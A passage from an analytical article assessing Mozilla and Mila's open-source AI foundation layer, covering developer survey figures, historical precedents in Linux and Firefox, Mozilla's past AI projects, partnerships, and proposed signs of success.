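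In September, Mozilla justified the project partly by writing that 79% of developers adding AI functionality use open models, but "only 53% of teams ever reach production", that is, put a system into real use.

In May 2026, the research firm SlashData ran a global survey with Mozilla of 1,494 developers who were adding AI functionality to their applications. Developers reported which kinds of model they used, whether those models had reached a pilot or production, and what difficulties they had. The results below are from SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models*, except for the last row, which is the first row multiplied by the third.

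| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Of those users, share at the pilot stage | 60% | 65% |
| Of those users, share in production | 51% | 63% |
| Share in production, businesses with 2–50 employees | 53% | 54% |
| Share in production, enterprises with over 1,000 | 57% | 73% |
| Of all developers, share in production | 40% | 45% |

The 79% who use open models are a share of all the developers, while the 51% who have one in production are a share of those users, so subtracting one figure from the other is a mistake. nocode.tech's *79% of Developers Use Open-Source AI But Only 51% Ship It* does so, reporting a "28-point gap" and adding that nearly a third of those who pick up open models never ship anything real. Out of 100 developers, 79 use open models and about 40 of them (51% of 79) have one in production. The other 39 don't, but some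 of them may have started only in April.

Even the correct number is hard to interpret without the same figure for closed models, because many software projects stall whatever model they use. Out of the same 100 developers, 71 use closed models and 45 have one in production, so 26 use closed models but have none in production. The share of users with a model in production is 12 points lower for open models. With more than a thousand users in each group, chance alone is very unlikely to explain that difference.

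The 53% figure is odd because Mozilla gave 51% in July, and in SlashData's results 53% is the figure for small businesses. If Mozilla meant small businesses, it should be compared with the 54% for closed models at small businesses. Open models therefore reach production about as often as closed ones at small businesses, the firms the partners most want to help, and the gap appears at large enterprises.

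SlashData concludes that the tools around open models are missing, since even companies with large budgets can't get many more of these models into production. That is plausible, but easier installation may not help a small firm much if its obstacle is organizing its files and deciding who may read them, which a closed model would also require. The foundation layer would need to help with that work too.

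The survey leaves other questions open. Half of the developers use both open and closed models, so someone might experiment with an open one and ship a closed one by choice, not because anything failed. SlashData's summary doesn't separate open models run on a company's own machines from those rented from a host. A manufacturer with no developers wouldn't be in the sample.

The reasons people stop using open models fit the partners' argument better. In Mozilla's full report, people who had stopped complained more about operating the models than people who still used them, while both groups complained about cost and compliance at similar rates. Across all respondents, 22% cited a lack of specialised support. Carey also says that deployments with an outside vendor reach production far more often than those a company builds alone. Companies that hire a vendor may also have better plans and more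 money, which could explain some of the difference, but the comparison is still a decent argument for involving Hypertec.

A low price won't be enough to get the software adopted. ITPro describes research in which developers typically chose closed models even when an open one performed better and cost less. Control may be a better selling point. According to the Eclipse Foundation, 55% of organisations gave avoiding lock-in as a main reason for choosing open source, 68% more than a year earlier.

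### How much the difference in size matters

The Mozilla Foundation had US$1.59 billion in assets at the end of 2024, as Hemmadi reported in April 2026. By then OpenAI had raised about 117 times as much and Anthropic 38 times as much. Google and Meta each planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic is inexact because it sets money raised over many years against assets on one day, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

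These numbers would be nearly decisive if Mila and Mozilla wanted to train a leading model, but the foundation layer will run other developers' models. Mila's share of conference papers is an even weaker guide, since Anthropic has a smaller share and makes some of the best models in the world.

Size matters more in sales and support. A closed provider can afford salespeople, security certifications and staff to help customers when the assistant stops working. The partners also compete with companies that don't train frontier models. Red Hat, which built its business on supporting Linux, sells several products for running AI on a company's own machines. Comparing the foundation layer's support staff with Red Hat's would be a better way to judge its chances than comparing Mozilla with OpenAI.

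### Linux and Firefox as precedents

Hemmadi reports that Surman expects a "switch to open source" in AI like the ones he saw in operating systems and browsers. Microsoft dominated both until Linux took over servers and supercomputers and Firefox won users from Internet Explorer.

Linux appeared in 1991 and ran on cheap personal computers. It behaved much like Unix, the expensive family of systems that many companies used on their servers, so administrators could keep using their skills and many of their programs. Its copyleft licence also reassured companies that a rival couldn't distribute an improved version and keep the source code secret. Hardware makers also backed it. IBM promised to spend US$1 billion on Linux in 2001 because a free operating system helped it sell machines and services. Today companies employ most of the people who write the core of Linux.

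Linux is a fairly good precedent for the foundation layer. Hypertec has much the same motive as IBM had, and software that accepts the OpenAI format would let developers keep most of their code. But users of the foundation layer can't make the next model, whereas Linux users could improve the whole system themselves. Linux also spread among professional administrators and, as Surman acknowledges, stayed rare on desktops, where ordinary people would have had to install and maintain it. A small manufacturer without an IT department seems more like those desktop users than like the administrators.

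Firefox had an easier start. When version 1.0 came out in 2004, Internet Explorer had over 90% of the market, and Microsoft had barely improved it for three years. Firefox had tabs and blocked pop-up advertisements, and anyone could install it in a few minutes and visit the same websites as before. It also had a rich customer in Google. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mozilla Corporation*, the company earned US$66.8 million in 2006, 85% of it from Google, and spent only US$19.8 million.

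The foundation layer has none of these advantages. OpenAI and Anthropic are not neglecting their products, installing a server takes longer than installing a browser, and nobody has offered to pay the partners for each user.

Firefox's share of the browser market peaked near 30% in 2009 and is now between 2.5% and 6%, depending on who measures it, according to Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral*. Google launched Chrome in 2008, promoted it on its own search page and later put it on Android phones. Chrome is built mostly on open source code, so its success was in a sense a win for open source, even though Mozilla lost the market. Mozilla and Mila could lose out in a similar way if a larger company adopted the interface contracts and sold a better package. The manufacturer would still benefit as long as it could swap the parts.

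### Mozilla's record in AI

Mozilla has built free AI software before and later stopped developing it. In 2017 it released DeepSpeech, a speech recognition program that people could run on their own computers. In 2020 it laid off about 250 people, and work on DeepSpeech ended soon afterwards. Some of its developers continued the work at a start-up, Coqui, which closed in early 2024. Common Voice, the collection of donated recordings that Mozilla started alongside DeepSpeech, is still growing.

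In 2023 Mozilla also bought Fakespot, a service that used AI to spot false product reviews, and closed it in July 2025. A month earlier it ended Orbit, an experimental Firefox add-on that summarised web pages. People who had installed DeepSpeech could keep using the last version after Mozilla stopped developing it, but Fakespot's users lost the service. That is a good argument for owning software, though a hospital considering Mozilla's software will notice that the company discontinued both.

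Llamafile, the program that packs a model into a single file, is a more hopeful case. Development slowed after its 2023 launch, but Mozilla.ai took over the project in 2025. Still, Mozilla has generally been better at starting AI projects than at maintaining them, and the foundation layer needs maintenance more than new projects.

Many long-time users would rather Mozilla left AI alone. In the comments on BrianFagioli's *Mozilla and Mila Team Up On Open Source AI Push* (2026), a post on the technology forum Slashdot, one reader wanted the money spent on fixing the browser. Another thought Mozilla was rushing to find a new business before AI destroyed search and, with it, Google's payments to Mozilla, which is close to Mozilla's own stated strategy. A third feared that "sovereign" AI would give governments more power over people. Others were pleased, and one thought it was time to support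 Mozilla again. A few dozen comments can't show what most Firefox users think, but they matter a little because Slashdot readers are the kind of people who might contribute code.

Mozilla's reply is that nobody has to use AI. In its January 2026 post *The State of Mozilla*, it acknowledged that some of its users hate AI and "don't want any of it". In its annual report, it promises that people can choose "when, how and even if" they use AI, and Firefox has since added a single switch that blocks its AI features. Mozilla also plans to spend roughly 80% of its 2026 budget on its core products. This addresses the fear of unwanted AI in the browser quite well, but not the objection that the other 20% should go to Firefox too.

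### Other alliances as routes to users

On 16 September, the day before the foundation layer's launch, Mozilla and Mistral announced a partnership that brought Mistral's model to Smart Window. Mozilla also opened the test version of Smart Window to users in France, with French-language support. Mistral, which argues that "open technology needs open distribution", says Britain and Germany should follow later in 2026.

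A browser can reach people easily because they don't have to install anything else. But someone who picks Mistral in Firefox is using a model on another company's servers and hasn't installed any part of the foundation layer, though she may come to trust open models and perhaps suggest one at work. The partnership would help the layer more directly if Mistral tested its new models against the interface contracts before releasing them, but neither Mozilla nor Mistral has announced such a plan.

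Transformer Lab, a start-up in Kitchener, Ontario, reaches a different group. Mozilla's venture fund has invested in it and in Adaption of San Francisco. University groups and young AI companies use Transformer Lab's open source tools to train, run and automatically evaluate models. These users could supply the small, specialised models an office needs, and the evaluation tools could do some of the testing that Mila would otherwise have to do.

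Governments may be the best route to adoption. Surman points to European plans for purchasing rules that favour open source. If Quebec's hospitals had to ask suppliers whether another company could replace each component, the suppliers would have a reason to follow the interface contracts, whatever they thought of Mozilla.

### Signs of success and failure

Downloads will be the easiest measure of adoption to publish but the least useful, because a single company whose test system fetches the software 50 times a day would add about 18,000 downloads a year. Installations are harder to count, since private software shouldn't report back to its makers without permission. The partners could ask organisations to register voluntarily, then ask them a year later whether they still use the software.

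These signs are easier to check from outside. The thresholds are only reasonable guesses.

| What to look at | Encouraging | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Installations without help from Mila, Mozilla or Hypertec | A few dozen in daily use a year after release | Only demonstrations and partners' own projects |
| Replacement of a component | An outside developer manages it from the published contract | Mila's engineers have to help every time |
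| Security fixes | A tested update within a week of the component's own fix | Known flaws stay open for months |
| New models | Tested settings within a few weeks | The recommended model is a year old |
| Contributors | People from several organisations can approve changes | Nearly all changes come from Mila |
| Users who stay | Most early users still have it after a year | They go back to a rented chatbot after the pilot |
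| Money for maintenance | Support contracts or a second government | Work slows when the initial money runs out |

Soon after the first standards appear, someone could test replacing a component. Two outside developers could each write a search program, and the manufacturer could try both with its own manuals and permissions. The code for the partners' memory tests is already public, so anyone can see whether outsiders report faults in it and how long they wait for an answer.
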